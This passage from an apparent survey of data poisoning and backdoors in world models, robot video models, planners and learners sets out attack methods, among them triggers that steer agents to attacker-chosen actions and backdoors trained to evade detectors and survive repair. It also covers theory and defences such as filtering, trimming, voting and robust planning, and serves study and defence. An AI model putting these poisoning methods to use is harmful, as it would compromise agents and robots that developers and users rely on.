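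In the main experiment, a policy learned to navigate around a wall by practising inside DINO-WM. The altered frames also contained a trigger object. When an episode began from one of these frames, the simulated future broke down unless the policy took an action the attacker had chosen. The policy could not reach the goal after a breakdown, so it learned to take the chosen action whenever it saw the trigger.

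Rathbun and colleagues altered 5% of the starting states, trained five policies and tested them in the task's own simulator. The policies chose actions close to the target much more often than clean policies did when the trigger was in view, and solved the task as well as clean policies when it wasn't. The paper gives these success rates only in a chart.

The attack was harder on r2Dreamer, a world model that produced a believable future even when its input was pure noise. Disturbing its predictions tended to move the agent to some other valid state, which might be better or worse. To reward the target action reliably, the attacker had to make the other actions lead to states with low value by the model's own estimate. Rathbun and colleagues still had to alter 25% of the starting states. The average distance from the target action fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on a pole-balancing task and from 1.41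 to 0.51 on an arm-reaching task, with no loss of normal performance on either.

This attack poisons data to induce a specific action, which Hu and colleagues did not attempt. But the final agent is a policy that has learned to respond to a trigger, and it does not plan. The attack works because the policy is trained on bad simulations thousands of times. A planner using the same clean world model at run time would be affected only if someone altered its input image, which would be a test-time attack.

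A further experiment used Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large model that generates video of a robot from a starting image and a written instruction. Altered images caused the model to show the robot doing something dangerous, such as putting a weapon in a gift box, despite a safe instruction. Averaged over nine objects, the dangerous action appeared in 42% of videos when the camera angle was unfamiliar and the instruction vague, but in 4% when the angle was familiar and the instruction specific. An attacker who makes the recordings can choose the camera angle but not the buyer's instructions.

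Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot policy on these videos. Many of the videos showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere, and the software for recovering the robot's actions from video failed on the new scenes. The model's built-in guardrail caught none of the attacks. It also failed to block direct requests for dangerous actions, such as picking up a handgun, so it may not have been designed for this purpose.

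### Backdoors in released models

A developer who downloads a finished world model depends on whoever trained it. Riaño and colleagues assume that the victim supplies its own clean data, goals and planner, and that the attacker loses all access after releasing the model. The attacker trains the model so that a visual trigger moves the latent state to a region the attacker chose in advance. There, the model predicts futures that make plans beginning with the target action look best to the planner.

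Besides moving the latent state, the attacker has to account for the planner's search. The search is not differentiable, so the attacker trains the model against a smooth approximation of it. When Riaño and colleagues removed this part of the training, the similarity between the planner's action and the target fell from 0.95 to 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Their results below are for LeWorldModel, whose planner searches for the sequence of actions that best reaches a goal image.

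| Task | Success with a clean model | Success with the poisoned model, no trigger | Success with the poisoned model and trigger | Similarity to target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
| Pushing a block | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Handling a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |

Clean models given the same trigger showed almost no movement towards the target action, so the trigger image alone does not explain the results. In one test on the reaching task, the planner followed the attacker's action while the trigger was in view and returned to its own goal when the trigger disappeared.

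Poisoning DreamerV3 also affected the policies trained inside it. On two tasks, these policies took the target action at every step when the trigger was present, and their return without the trigger fell by less than 2%. On a four-legged walking task, the return without the trigger fell from 697 to 519, which a developer might notice. When the attacker had prepared the model for walking but the victim used it for running, the trigger still ruined performance, but only four of the six joints followed the target.

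Huang and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, the planner in Hu and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues' training raises the scores of plans that start with the target action above those of the strongest rival plans. While the trigger was visible, the typical distance between the planner's action and the target fell from 0.88 to 0.22 on one group of tasks, from 0.75 to 0.42 on another and from 1.02 to 0.09 on a third. Normal performance did not fall in any group.

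They compared this with simpler ways of poisoning the model. Teaching it to predict a high reward for the target action reduced the distance only to 0.82 on the first group and 0.91 on the third, and increased it on the second. TD-MPC2 also uses a value estimate in its scores, which may outweigh the few false rewards. Changing only the latent state had even less effect on the first and third groups. An existing backdoor method that also trains on the resulting decision did much better than these simpler methods, and beat theirs on the second group with a distance of 0.32. These comparisons support the idea that an attacker has to account for how the planner ranks its options.

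*TrojanWorld* was also designed to keep the agent on the attacker's course after the trigger disappears. This often worked for policies trained in simulation, but the planner mostly returned to normal. Huang and colleagues call their trigger physical because it is an object in the scene rather than an edit to the image, but in the experiments the simulator drew both.

### What remained after repair

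Riaño and colleagues tried to repair the poisoned LeWorldModel on the reaching task using clean data. Before repair, the planner's action was close to the attacker's target action in 95% of steps with the trigger. Fine-tuning reduced this to 39%, and the best repair that kept the model useful reduced it to 27%. But the agent still succeeded in at most 8% of episodes with the trigger, compared with 67% to 82% without it. The attacker lost much of its control over the action but could still make the agent fail.

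Attempts to repair DreamerV3 were less successful. After ordinary fine-tuning, policies still took the target action at every triggered step. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed the backdoor but also cut the normal return from about 950 to 670. Huang and colleagues found that removing inactive neurons from DreamerV3 weakened the attack after the trigger disappeared, but hardly affected it while the trigger was in view. One of their other two defences lowered normal performance by a third without weakening the attack, and the other had almost no effect.

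Checks on clean data also gave incomplete protection. Only one of the four poisoned DreamerV3 models that Riaño and colleagues examined had prediction errors outside the normal range for clean models. A detector that flags images whose latent state barely changes when they are blended with other images found the triggers perfectly. The researchers then trained a backdoor to evade it, which reduced the detector to chance accuracy, and the attack still took control in at least 96% of triggered episodes. Even an accurate detector would not provide a safe action for the robot, whose controller has to output some action at every step.

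## How much must the attacker know and control?

Most of the successful attacks described so far assumed a powerful attacker. Kinsey's attacker knew the training data and training method and could change every record. Hu and colleagues' attacker knew the world model's weights. Other researchers have relaxed these assumptions one or two at a time, mostly for systems without a planner.

### What share of the records is enough?

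Learning theorists have studied how well any learner could resist instance-targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the learner to get one particular case wrong. The learner predicts a yes-or-no label. The attacker sees the training records and the target case with its true label, and can replace up to a fraction η of the records with anything. The learner then trains on the altered records without knowing which case is the target.

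The achievable error depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For models that label a case positive when a single feature is above some cutoff, d is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if some model in the family is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Suppose that ten rare kinds of case each make up 1% of the records, and that the label of one kind reveals nothing about the others. Because so few records cover each kind, an attacker who can replace 1% of the records can remove nearly everything the learner knows about whichever kind is the target. The learner then has to guess, so it gets about half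 of the rare cases wrong when they are targeted, or 5% of all cases.

Usually no model in the family is always right. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee over the best model in the family is about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and 1% of the records poisoned, √(dη) is 0.1, ten times dη. To halve the excess error, a defender would have to cut the attacker's share of the data to a quarter of its original size.

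To achieve this rate, the learner has to make some random choices. Suppose there is only one kind of case and its label is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The learner sees 10,000 past tosses and predicts the next one, and the attacker knows how that one will land. If the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, the attacker can make it wrong about 98% of the time by changing 100 tosses, because the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. Without the attack, the learner would be wrong half the time.

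Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any deterministic learner there is a problem on which an attacker can make the learner's error at least twice that of the best model. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same result as driving the learner's error close to 1. The two descriptions agree when the best possible error is close to one half, as it is when predicting a fair coin flip.

Now suppose the learner picks a threshold at random between 40% and 60%, and predicts heads if the share of heads is above it. By changing 100 tosses, the attacker can move the share by one percentage point. This changes the prediction only if the share was already within a point of the threshold, which happens about one time in ten. The error rises from 50% to about 55%, even if the attacker sees the threshold before choosing which tosses to change. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner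 can get the same guarantee whether or not attackers see its random choices. But a random threshold can make predictions worse when there is no attack. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, this learner still predicts tails in a quarter of cases.

Collecting more data does not remove the problem if the poisoned share η stays the same. For any learner, there is a fixed distribution of cases on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

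### What an error bound means for a decision

These theorems concern labels, but they also apply to some planners. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that picking one option from a list by its predicted cost is equivalent to classification. With two options, the label of a training record is whichever option turned out better, and the error rate is the share of wrong choices. If the regret from a wrong choice is never more than R, the average regret is at most R times the error rate.

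A planner that combines many predictions may be more exposed. If it uses 20 labels and an attacker can make each one wrong in 1% of cases, at least one label could be wrong in up to 20% of cases. The share of wrong decisions may be much lower, because a wrong label does not change the decision when the margin is wide enough.

The theorems give a defender limited assurance about any particular decision. With an error rate of 5%, 95% of decisions may be safe while the one the attacker is targeting is not. The rates also apply to the best possible learner, and a typical two-stage model uses an ordinary regression that may do much worse.

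### Which models can the attacker reach?

To get a particular decision, an attacker can aim for a target model that would produce it, as in Koh and colleagues' KKT attack. With that method, the attacker has to fix the number of poisoned records in advance. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, add the records one at a time:

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean records and any poison added so far.
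2. The attacker finds the possible record on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. The attacker adds that record and returns to step 1.

This example uses the earlier choice between two sites, but with ten copies of each training record. The fitted slope is still 2, so the company predicts 6 for site 1 and prefers it to site 2, which is worth 5. The attacker may add records with a feature of at most 3 and an outcome of at least 0, and aims for a slope of 1.6, which would lower the prediction to 4.8. The method first adds four records with a feature of 3 and an outcome of 0. The prediction falls to 5.64, 5.32, 5.03 and then 4.77, so the company switches to site 2 after the fourth record.

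The method has a convergence guarantee. Let L be the total loss on the clean data. After T added records, there is no possible record on which the trained model's loss exceeds the target model's by more than

(α(T) + L(w_target) − L(w_clean)) / (γT),

where γ is a constant for the given task and target model. The term α(T) comes from the theory of online learning and grows only like log T under the paper's assumptions, so the whole expression tends to zero. (The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, 1/√T.) The guarantee requires a convex training loss with suitable regularisation, and a target model that training on some data set could produce.

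Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned records. Without regularisation, it is the largest value, over all alternative weights w, of

(L(w_target) − L(w)) / (the most by which any one record can favour w_target over w).

The numerator is how much better w fits the clean data than the target weights do. The denominator is the most that one added record can reduce this advantage. As long as any advantage remains, training will not produce the target weights. For the target slope of 1.6, the bound is 3.89, so the attacker needs at least four records.

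A target slope of 1 would also make the company choose site 2, but the bound for that slope is 15.6 records. The attacker should therefore aim for weights just past the point where the decision changes. A defender who proves that one target model is out of reach has not protected the decision if other weights would also lead to the choice the attacker wants.

In one experiment, the attacker wanted a classifier trained on 15,682 census records to label a group of low-income people as high-income. For three groups, a new attack on a support vector machine added between 1,866 and 2,163 records. Any attack that only adds records would have needed at least 1,667 to 1,863, depending on the group, to produce the same models. The classifier's accuracy on these groups fell from 100% to 0.5% or less, while the KKT attack, with the same number of records, left it between 7% and 20%. On two image tasks,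 the new attack added 1.3 to 2.1 times as many examples as the lower bound, so an attack that adds fewer examples may exist.

These attackers knew all the clean data and the training method, and could add records with any features and labels. Kinsey's attacker, who can only shift existing records, may be unable to make the model learn the same weights.

### Reconstructing the predictor from its decisions

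Many attackers cannot see the victim's weights. Kinsey found that poison can transfer between two-stage and decision-focused models, which suggests that an approximate substitute for the victim's model may be enough. Elmachtoub and colleagues show how an attacker who can submit cases and see the resulting decisions could build one.

In the two-site example, the observer submits different feature values to find the point where the company switches sites. If that point is between 0 and 10, ten queries that each halve the range locate it to within 0.01. The switch is at 2.5 and site 2 is worth 5, so the slope must be 5/2.5 = 2. The observer learns little from a decision far from the switch, but can work out the weights almost exactly from two nearby feature values that lead to different decisions.

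With more options, the attack alternates between two steps. The attacker fits a linear predictor that makes every observed decision optimal, then submits cases that the fitted predictor places close to a boundary between decisions. If the fitted predictor is wrong, some case close to a boundary will reveal it. In tests on synthetic problems, three rounds brought the median prediction error close to zero.

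Whether an attacker can recover the predictor from the planner's decisions depends on the planner's constraints. Suppose a company funds every project whose predicted value is positive. Its decisions reveal only the sign of each prediction, not its size, so no number of queries will recover the predictor. If the projects share a budget too small to fund them all, the planner has to compare them, and its choices reveal their relative predicted values. For such planners, Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that a linear predictor that leads to the same decisions as the victim's in every possible case must match the victim's predictor up to a positive scale factor.

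The defender can also blur the boundaries between decisions. When the predicted costs are within a small angle ε of a boundary, the proposed defence sometimes returns a neighbouring decision. It stores each choice and reuses it when the query is repeated, so an attacker cannot average out the randomness. Near a boundary, the decisions on either side have nearly equal predicted costs, so the average regret, measured by the predicted costs, grows at most in proportion to ε.

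With ε = 0.0015, the defence still raised attackers' median error after 3,000 queries, although the error fell as they made more queries. On a video recommendation task, strong versions of the defence hurt the boundary attack more than a simpler attack, because the boundary attack relies on the answers that the defence alters. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the defence and adjusted for it.

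The paper does not study poisoning, but an attacker could use the reconstructed predictor to look for cases with a narrow predicted margin, since the unknown scale factor does not change how cases rank by margin. Computing the poison also requires knowing how the weights respond to the training data. The decisions do not reveal the training records, so the attacker would need those records or similar ones from another source.

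### An unknown learner in an unknown environment

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich assume much less knowledge in *Spiking Pitch Black* (2022). The attacker targets a reinforcement-learning agent without knowing the agent's learning method or the rules of its environment. The attacker can only adjust physical settings of the training environment, such as friction or gravity, and watch what the agent does. The attacker wants the agent to learn a chosen policy with as little change to the environment as possible.

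The attacker is also a learning agent. After each stretch of the victim's training, a neural network compresses the victim's recent states and actions into a short list of numbers. To make this list informative, the attacker trains two more networks to predict the victim's next action and the next state from it. The attacker compares the list with one computed from examples of the desired behaviour, and learns which adjustments bring the two closer.

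Xu and colleagues report that the attack performed comparably to one with full knowledge on a grid navigation task and also worked on a deep-learning agent in a continuous control task. But it requires extensive access, because the attacker has to change the environment repeatedly while the victim trains and reset it for many practice episodes to learn the attack. A vendor who supplies a training simulator might have this access, but someone who sells a finished data set would not.

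### Victims that retrain from scratch

MetaPoison allows for the victim's unknown starting weights by averaging over many networks. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, instead prepare for a bad case:

minimise over the poison: the largest value of Q(w* + v) over all small shifts v.

Here w* denotes the weights of a network trained on the poisoned data, and Q is the attacker's loss. The attacker shifts the weights slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the poison against the resulting network. The attacker hopes that poison that works on the shifted network will also work on whatever network the victim trains.

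This could matter for planners too. In the decision-focused version of the two-site example, a small shift in the features left the company's choice dependent on where training stopped, and only a larger shift made the flip certain. Poison designed for the worst case would use the larger shift. The sharpness-aware method accounts only for weights close to one trained network, so it can't guarantee the flip.

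He and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. The attacker wanted the victim's network, newly trained from random weights, to assign one chosen image to a chosen wrong class. The researchers combined the method with the gradient matching from Witches' Brew and ran each setting 50 times. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 1% of training images altered | 0.2% of training images altered |
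|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 71% |
| 8 | 48% | 32% |
| 4 | 17% | 11% |

Altering one-fifth as many images made much less difference than making the change to each image a quarter as large. So limiting how many records one contributor can supply may do little to stop this kind of attack, at least if the contributor can alter each record noticeably. At the largest setting, with 1% of images altered, gradient matching alone succeeded 73% of the time and MetaPoison 43%.

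The attacker also benefited from knowing the victim's type of network. He and colleagues prepared the poison on ResNet18. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when the victim also used ResNet18, 48% when it used VGG11, another image network, and 42% when it used a vision transformer, which has a very different structure. When the victim used ResNet18 but trained on blends of pairs of images, a common technique called Mix-Up, the attack succeeded 66% of the time.

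### Attackers who see the data only as they arrive

Some systems update their model after every new record, so the attacker cannot study the whole data set first. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who intercepts each record, may alter it, and passes it on. The attacker knows the victim's current weights and its update rule, but not which records will come next. At each step it pays a cost

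λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (the size of the change to the record),

and it wants the total cost over time to be small.

This is a planning problem in which the attacker tries to control the victim's model. The attacker draws a likely sequence of future records from those it has already seen, plans alterations for the next few steps, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next record arrives. The paper reports near-optimal attacks on synthetic and real data. It also describes a version in which the attacker learns by trial and error and does not need to know the update rule.

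Not knowing future records adds to the attacker's cost. If the records come from a finite set, this extra cost shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of records already seen. The paper's exact bound is loose. With 100 distinct records, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the attacker would have to see about 12,000 records before the bound fell below the largest possible cost. The experiments are better evidence that the attack is practical.

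A more recent attack, from *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026), assumes less knowledge of the victim. It targets systems that repeatedly choose one option from several, such as an item to recommend, and learn from the reward. The attacker sees each option's features and the victim's choice, but not the rewards or the victim's weights. It uses these choices to train a substitute model, which it updates regularly because the victim keeps learning. It then picks promising rounds and alters the features just before the victim chooses, to make the victim give its highest rating to the option the substitute rates lowest.

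The attacker also has to learn how much to favour success over concealment, which it does by trying different balances and keeping those that work. In the standard tests, it could attack 200 of 5,000 rounds. On data from the review site Yelp, it succeeded in 79% and 77% of attacks on two victims that always take the option with the highest optimistic estimate. It succeeded in 66% of attacks on a victim that chooses partly at random, and in 58% and 53% on two designed to resist corrupted data.

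The altered features influence the current choice directly, as in a test-time attack, and also enter the data the victim learns from. The experiments do not separate these two effects, so the rates do not measure poisoning alone.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is also doubtful. It relies on a margin equal to the true gap in value between the best option and the attacker's option, minus the most that the altered features can change that gap. The paper describes a positive margin as one where the attacker can close the gap, but by the formula, a positive margin means the gap is too wide to close.

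### Assumptions and evidence

| What an attacker might seem to need | Evidence that less can be enough | What the attacker still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Control of much of the data | He and colleagues changed the label of one image in 71% of runs by altering 0.2% of the training images | Fairly large changes to each image, and the victim's type of network |
| Luck in reaching the right weights | Suya and colleagues prove convergence to any attainable target model | A convex training loss, full knowledge of the data, and freedom to add any record |
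| Access to the predictor's weights | Elmachtoub and colleagues recovered linear predictors from decisions alone | Free choice of queries and constraints that make options compete; no one used the result for poisoning in these tests |
| Knowledge of the learner and its environment | Xu and colleagues came close to an attack with full knowledge on a grid task | Control of the environment's settings during training |
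| Knowledge of the victim's random starting weights | He and colleagues succeeded in 80% of runs on CIFAR-10 against networks retrained from scratch, with the largest changes to 1% of the images | An image classifier as the victim; they did not test planners |
| Sight of the whole data set in advance | Zhang and colleagues report near-optimal attacks on records as they arrive | The victim's current weights and a chance to alter every record |
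| Sight of the victim's weights and rewards | Telikani and Gandomi succeeded in 53% to 79% of attacks on Yelp data | Access to the features at the moment of decision |

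## Which defences protect the decision?

Most defences against data poisoning are designed to keep a model's average error low, and researchers have usually tested them against attacks meant to raise that error. Low average error isn't enough to protect a planner, because an attacker may care about only one decision. A defender can act on the data before training, on how the model learns, or on how the planner uses the model's prediction.

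### Removing suspicious records

The simplest defence drops unusual records before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how much damage an attacker could still do. The paper covers two-class classifiers and an attacker who adds records to a clean data set. One filter drops records that are too far from the average of their class. Another measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

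Their guarantee rests on a short argument. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model fits the clean and poisoned records together at least as well as any other weights w do. Its average loss on the clean records is therefore at most

(average loss of w on the clean records) + η × (largest loss of w on any record the filter allows),

where η is the number of added records divided by the number of clean ones. If some w has an average loss of 0.1 on the clean records and never more than 2 on a permitted record, then 3% poison can raise the trained model's loss to at most 0.16. An algorithm searches for the w that gives the lowest bound, by repeatedly finding the worst permitted record and adjusting w to it. The records it finds also form an attack, which shows how close the bound is to what an attacker could achieve. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes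 that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter removes no important clean records.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that when the filters knew the true class averages, adding 30% poisoned records to either of two image data sets did not raise the error above 4%. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A real defender also has to estimate the class averages from data that the attacker may have altered. On one of the image sets, 30% poison shifted those estimates enough to raise the error to 40%.

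Koh and colleagues later got past five common filters with the same poisoned data. They placed poisoned records close together to evade filters that remove records far from their neighbours. To evade filters that rely on averages or a fitted model, they searched only among records that those filters would keep. Adding 3% poison raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

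These experiments measured overall error, and even a certified limit on overall error does not protect the one decision an attacker targets. Filters also detect little when an attacker shifts every record slightly, as Kinsey's attacker does. In the example of a company choosing between two sites, adding 0.5 to each feature gives the records (1.5, 2), (2.5, 4) and (3.5, 6), which lie on a straight line, so none stands out.

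A filter set to discard the most unusual 5% of records will do so even when nobody has tampered with the data, and a planner for emergencies may need those records. A defender could instead inspect the records that most affect the decision margin, using the calculation by Zhang, Amin and Perakis described earlier.

### Trimming during training

TRIM, a defence for linear regression from Jagielski and colleagues, removes records while fitting the model. The defender has to specify how many records are poisoned.

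1. TRIM sets aside that number of records at random and fits a model to the rest.
2. It measures how far this model's prediction is from the outcome in every record, including those it set aside.
3. It keeps the records with the smallest errors, in the same number as before, and fits the model again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

In the earlier attack, adding four false records to ten copies of each of the company's three records was enough to make the company choose site 2. Whichever 30 records TRIM starts with, the four false ones fit worst, so TRIM drops them, predicts 6 and restores the right choice.

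In tests on health, loan and house-price data with between 4% and 20% of the training records poisoned, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's and took about 0.02 seconds. Older methods were much less reliable. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, then made it about three times worse. RANSAC, which fits random subsets to find outliers, reduced it to 4.7 times the original.

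Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for the best possible choice of records to keep, which TRIM may not find. If α is the ratio of poisoned to clean records, the resulting model's mean squared error on some fraction 1 − α of the clean records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. With 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned records, the error on some 800 of the clean records is at most 1.25 times that loss. The guarantee does not cover the other 200 clean records, which could include the ones most like the attacker's target.

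TRIM works only if enough records are untouched. If the attacker instead adds 0.5 to all 30 features and the defender assumes four records are poisoned, TRIM drops four of the records with the smallest feature. The remaining 26 are all poisoned, the prediction is 4.96, and the company still chooses site 2. On clean data, TRIM discards the genuine records that fit worst. It also made one of the poisoned world models described earlier worse.

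The attacks on TRIM aimed to raise overall error. One data set concerned the dose of the blood thinner warfarin, a prediction that is nearly a decision. Without a defence, poisoning 20% of the training data changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139% in one type of model. The tests of TRIM measured squared error, not the change in dose.

### Voting among separately trained models

A defender can limit the influence of each record by splitting the data into parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. Suppose the company's 30 records form ten parts, each with one record of each kind. Before the attack, all ten models choose site 1. The attacker's four false records can affect at most four parts, so site 1 still wins by at least six votes to four. A single model trained on all the data would have switched to site 2.

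*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a fixed log. It assigns each recorded episode to a part using only that episode's contents, so altering one episode cannot move the others. Adding or removing an episode affects one part, and replacing one affects up to two. If the attacker can affect K parts, the chosen action cannot change as long as it leads the runner-up by more than 2K votes.

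This guarantee applies directly to the decision. It covers every attack of the permitted size, even by someone who knows the whole system, so it does not depend on which attacks the defender tested. However, it only ensures that the action is the same one the voting models would have taken on clean data, and that action may be a bad one.

The vote may be close at the moments that matter most, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. Wu and colleagues therefore also count votes from recent steps. Suppose 50 models prefer an action by 26 to 24 now, but preferred it by 40 to 10 at each of the previous four steps. One corrupted model could erase the current lead. Over all five steps the lead is 122 votes, and each corrupted model can reduce it by at most ten, so the action is safe against 12 corrupted models. However, old votes can outweigh current ones when the situation requires a sudden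 change of action.

COPA also provides a lower limit on total reward. It works out which actions the attacker could cause at each state, follows the possible paths and finds the lowest total. In tests on three environments, the certified limits varied with the environment and the training method. *COPA* proves that finding the best possible limit is NP-complete for voting over a fixed window of steps, so the method uses a faster calculation that may understate the guaranteed reward. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also offers both kinds of guarantee, but its guarantee that an action stays unchanged holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure.

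The same voting could protect a two-stage model if each predictor's planner voted for a decision. It would work best with a short list of options, because ten models would rarely produce exactly the same portfolio shares. Each model would also learn from only a tenth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. And the guarantee would not cover an attacker who shifts every record. If all the company's features rise by 0.5, all ten models predict 4.92 for site 1, and all ten votes go to site 2.

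### Practising against attackers

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) use it to protect a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a neural network that reads a log of its recent actions and rewards to choose its next action. The log lets the DPT adapt to a new task without changing its weights. The attacker falsifies rewards in the log while the DPT is in use, rather than poisoning the data that set its weights.

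During training, each of 200 practice tasks has its own attacker, which learns to reduce the agent's true reward and is penalized for exceeding its budget, while the agent learns to choose the best action despite the false rewards. In the main test, the agent made 500 choices among five options with unknown average rewards, and the attacker could falsify about 40% of the rewards the agent saw. The table shows the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

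| Agent | Loss under an attack trained against that agent | Loss with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DPT with adversarial training | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary DPT | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 8.7 |
| A method that ignores extreme rewards | 82.5 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the harm here and only slightly worsened performance on clean data. The loss was larger in a grid world with two goals, where the agent's reward without an attack fell by 13%, from 307 to 267. Under attacks trained against each agent, adversarial training raised the reward from 144 to 242.

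The protection depended on the kind of attacker the agent had trained against. An agent trained against simpler attackers lost 88 when the attacker could adjust to its recent choices. Training against these adaptive attackers cut the loss to 37, but raised the average loss with true rewards from 14 to 21. The method also requires knowing the best actions in the practice tasks. All the attackers tried to lower the agent's reward, and none tried to make the agent follow a policy the attacker had chosen.

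### Planning for uncertain predictions

A planner can also allow for errors in its prediction. The counter-strategy against deceptive poachers does this by planning for the least favourable behaviour consistent with the data.

Suppose the company sees the poisoned features 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, with outcomes 2, 4 and 6, and knows that each feature may be off by up to 0.5. If the true features were 2, 3 and 4, the prediction for site 1 from clean data would be 4.14. If they were 1, 2 and 3, it would be 6. All other possible true features give predictions between these two.

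Worst-case planning picks the option with the highest minimum value. Site 1 might be worth only 4.14 and site 2 is worth 5, so it picks site 2. Minimising the largest regret compares the most the company could lose by choosing each site instead of the other. Choosing site 1 could lose 5 − 4.14 = 0.86, while choosing site 2 could lose 6 − 5 = 1 because site 1 might be worth 6, so this rule picks site 1.

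The next table compares these rules when site 1 is really worth 6. In the last column, nobody has altered the features 1, 2 and 3, but the company still allows for errors of up to 0.5. The prediction for site 1 could then be anywhere from 4.92 to 7.54.

| Planning rule | Choice on poisoned data | Choice on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the prediction | site 2, regret 1 | site 1, regret 0 |
| Best worst case | site 2, regret 1 | site 2, regret 1 |
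| Smallest possible largest regret | site 1, regret 0 | site 1, regret 0 |

Worst-case planning limits how bad the outcome can be, but such a cautious rule can be easy for the seller of the safe option to exploit. Here, the owner of site 2 gets the sale without poisoning the data.

The regret rule does better here, but only narrowly. It chooses site 1 when the middle of the range, 5.07 on the poisoned data, is above the value of site 2. If site 2 were worth 5.1, the poison would succeed. The rule also fails if the company underestimates the attacker. Allowing for errors of only 0.25 gives a range from 4.50 to 5.41, and the rule picks site 2. With a more complex model, the range is hard to find, because the defender has to search over every possible clean data set and work out what training on it would produce.

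Ordinary decision-focused training is also designed to minimise regret, as Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith explain in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (2024). But it minimises average regret over the records it receives, so false records can skew the resulting model.

### Predictors that expect the truth to shift

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, build caution into the predictor instead. Their adversary leaves the training data alone. After the system has made its decision, the adversary shifts the true outcome θ by an amount ε of size at most r. Robust decision-focused training prepares for this by choosing weights w that

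maximise Σ f(x*(g(u, w)), θ + ε*),

where ε* is the permitted shift that makes the decision worst. The robust two-stage model faces the same shifts, but trains its predictor to match the shifted outcomes θ + ε*.

The paper treats this as a game in which the model moves first and the adversary responds. It proves that, for a predictor flexible enough to fit every case, preparing for the shift can help only if the objective is asymmetric around the best decision. For example, a hospital expects to need 100 beds, but demand could shift by 10 either way. It loses 3 for each missing bed and 1 for each spare bed. If it orders 100 beds, it could lose 30. If it orders 105, it loses at most 15, whether demand turns out to be 90 or 110, but it loses 5 if demand is 100 after all. If missing and spare beds led to equal losses, ordering 100 would already be the safest choice.

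Johnson-Yu and colleagues define regret as the best value without a shift minus the worst value the adversary can cause, and prove that

0 ≤ regret of robust decision-focused model ≤ regret of robust two-stage model ≤ 2L‖θ̂ − θ‖ + Lr.

Here θ̂ is the robust two-stage model's prediction, and L is the most the utility can change per unit change in the decision or the outcome. In the hospital example, L is 3. For a model that predicts exactly 100, the upper limit is 30, which matches the loss from ordering 100 beds.

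The paper also claims that the gap between the two models can be strict, but its proof assumes that the robust two-stage model would keep predicting the original value. In the hospital example, raising the prediction from 100 to 104 would reduce the model's error from 10 to 6, because the adversary would still raise demand to 110. The model would therefore keep raising its prediction to about 105, which is also the best answer for the decision-focused model.

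Even without robust training, the decision-focused models did better in experiments than both two-stage models on the two asymmetric problems, which were hospital beds and choosing the most useful of several resources. Robust training improved the bed decisions mainly when the shifts were large, and made the results on the resource problem less variable. On a portfolio problem with a symmetric objective, the robust models unexpectedly beat the ordinary ones, probably because the predictors could not fit every case. All the models did about equally well at choosing websites for advertisements.

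In Farhat's knapsack results, by contrast, the models with the lowest regret were harmed most by attacks on regret. Those attacks changed the input features instead of the outcomes, so a model can resist one kind of change and still be vulnerable to the other.

Robust training is slower because it searches for the worst shift for each record at every pass, usually from several starting points. Its adversary targets the quality of the decision but acts after training, so the experiments do not measure protection against poisoned data. If the training outcomes are false, the model will be trained to withstand shifts around the wrong values.

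### Planning from a corrupted log

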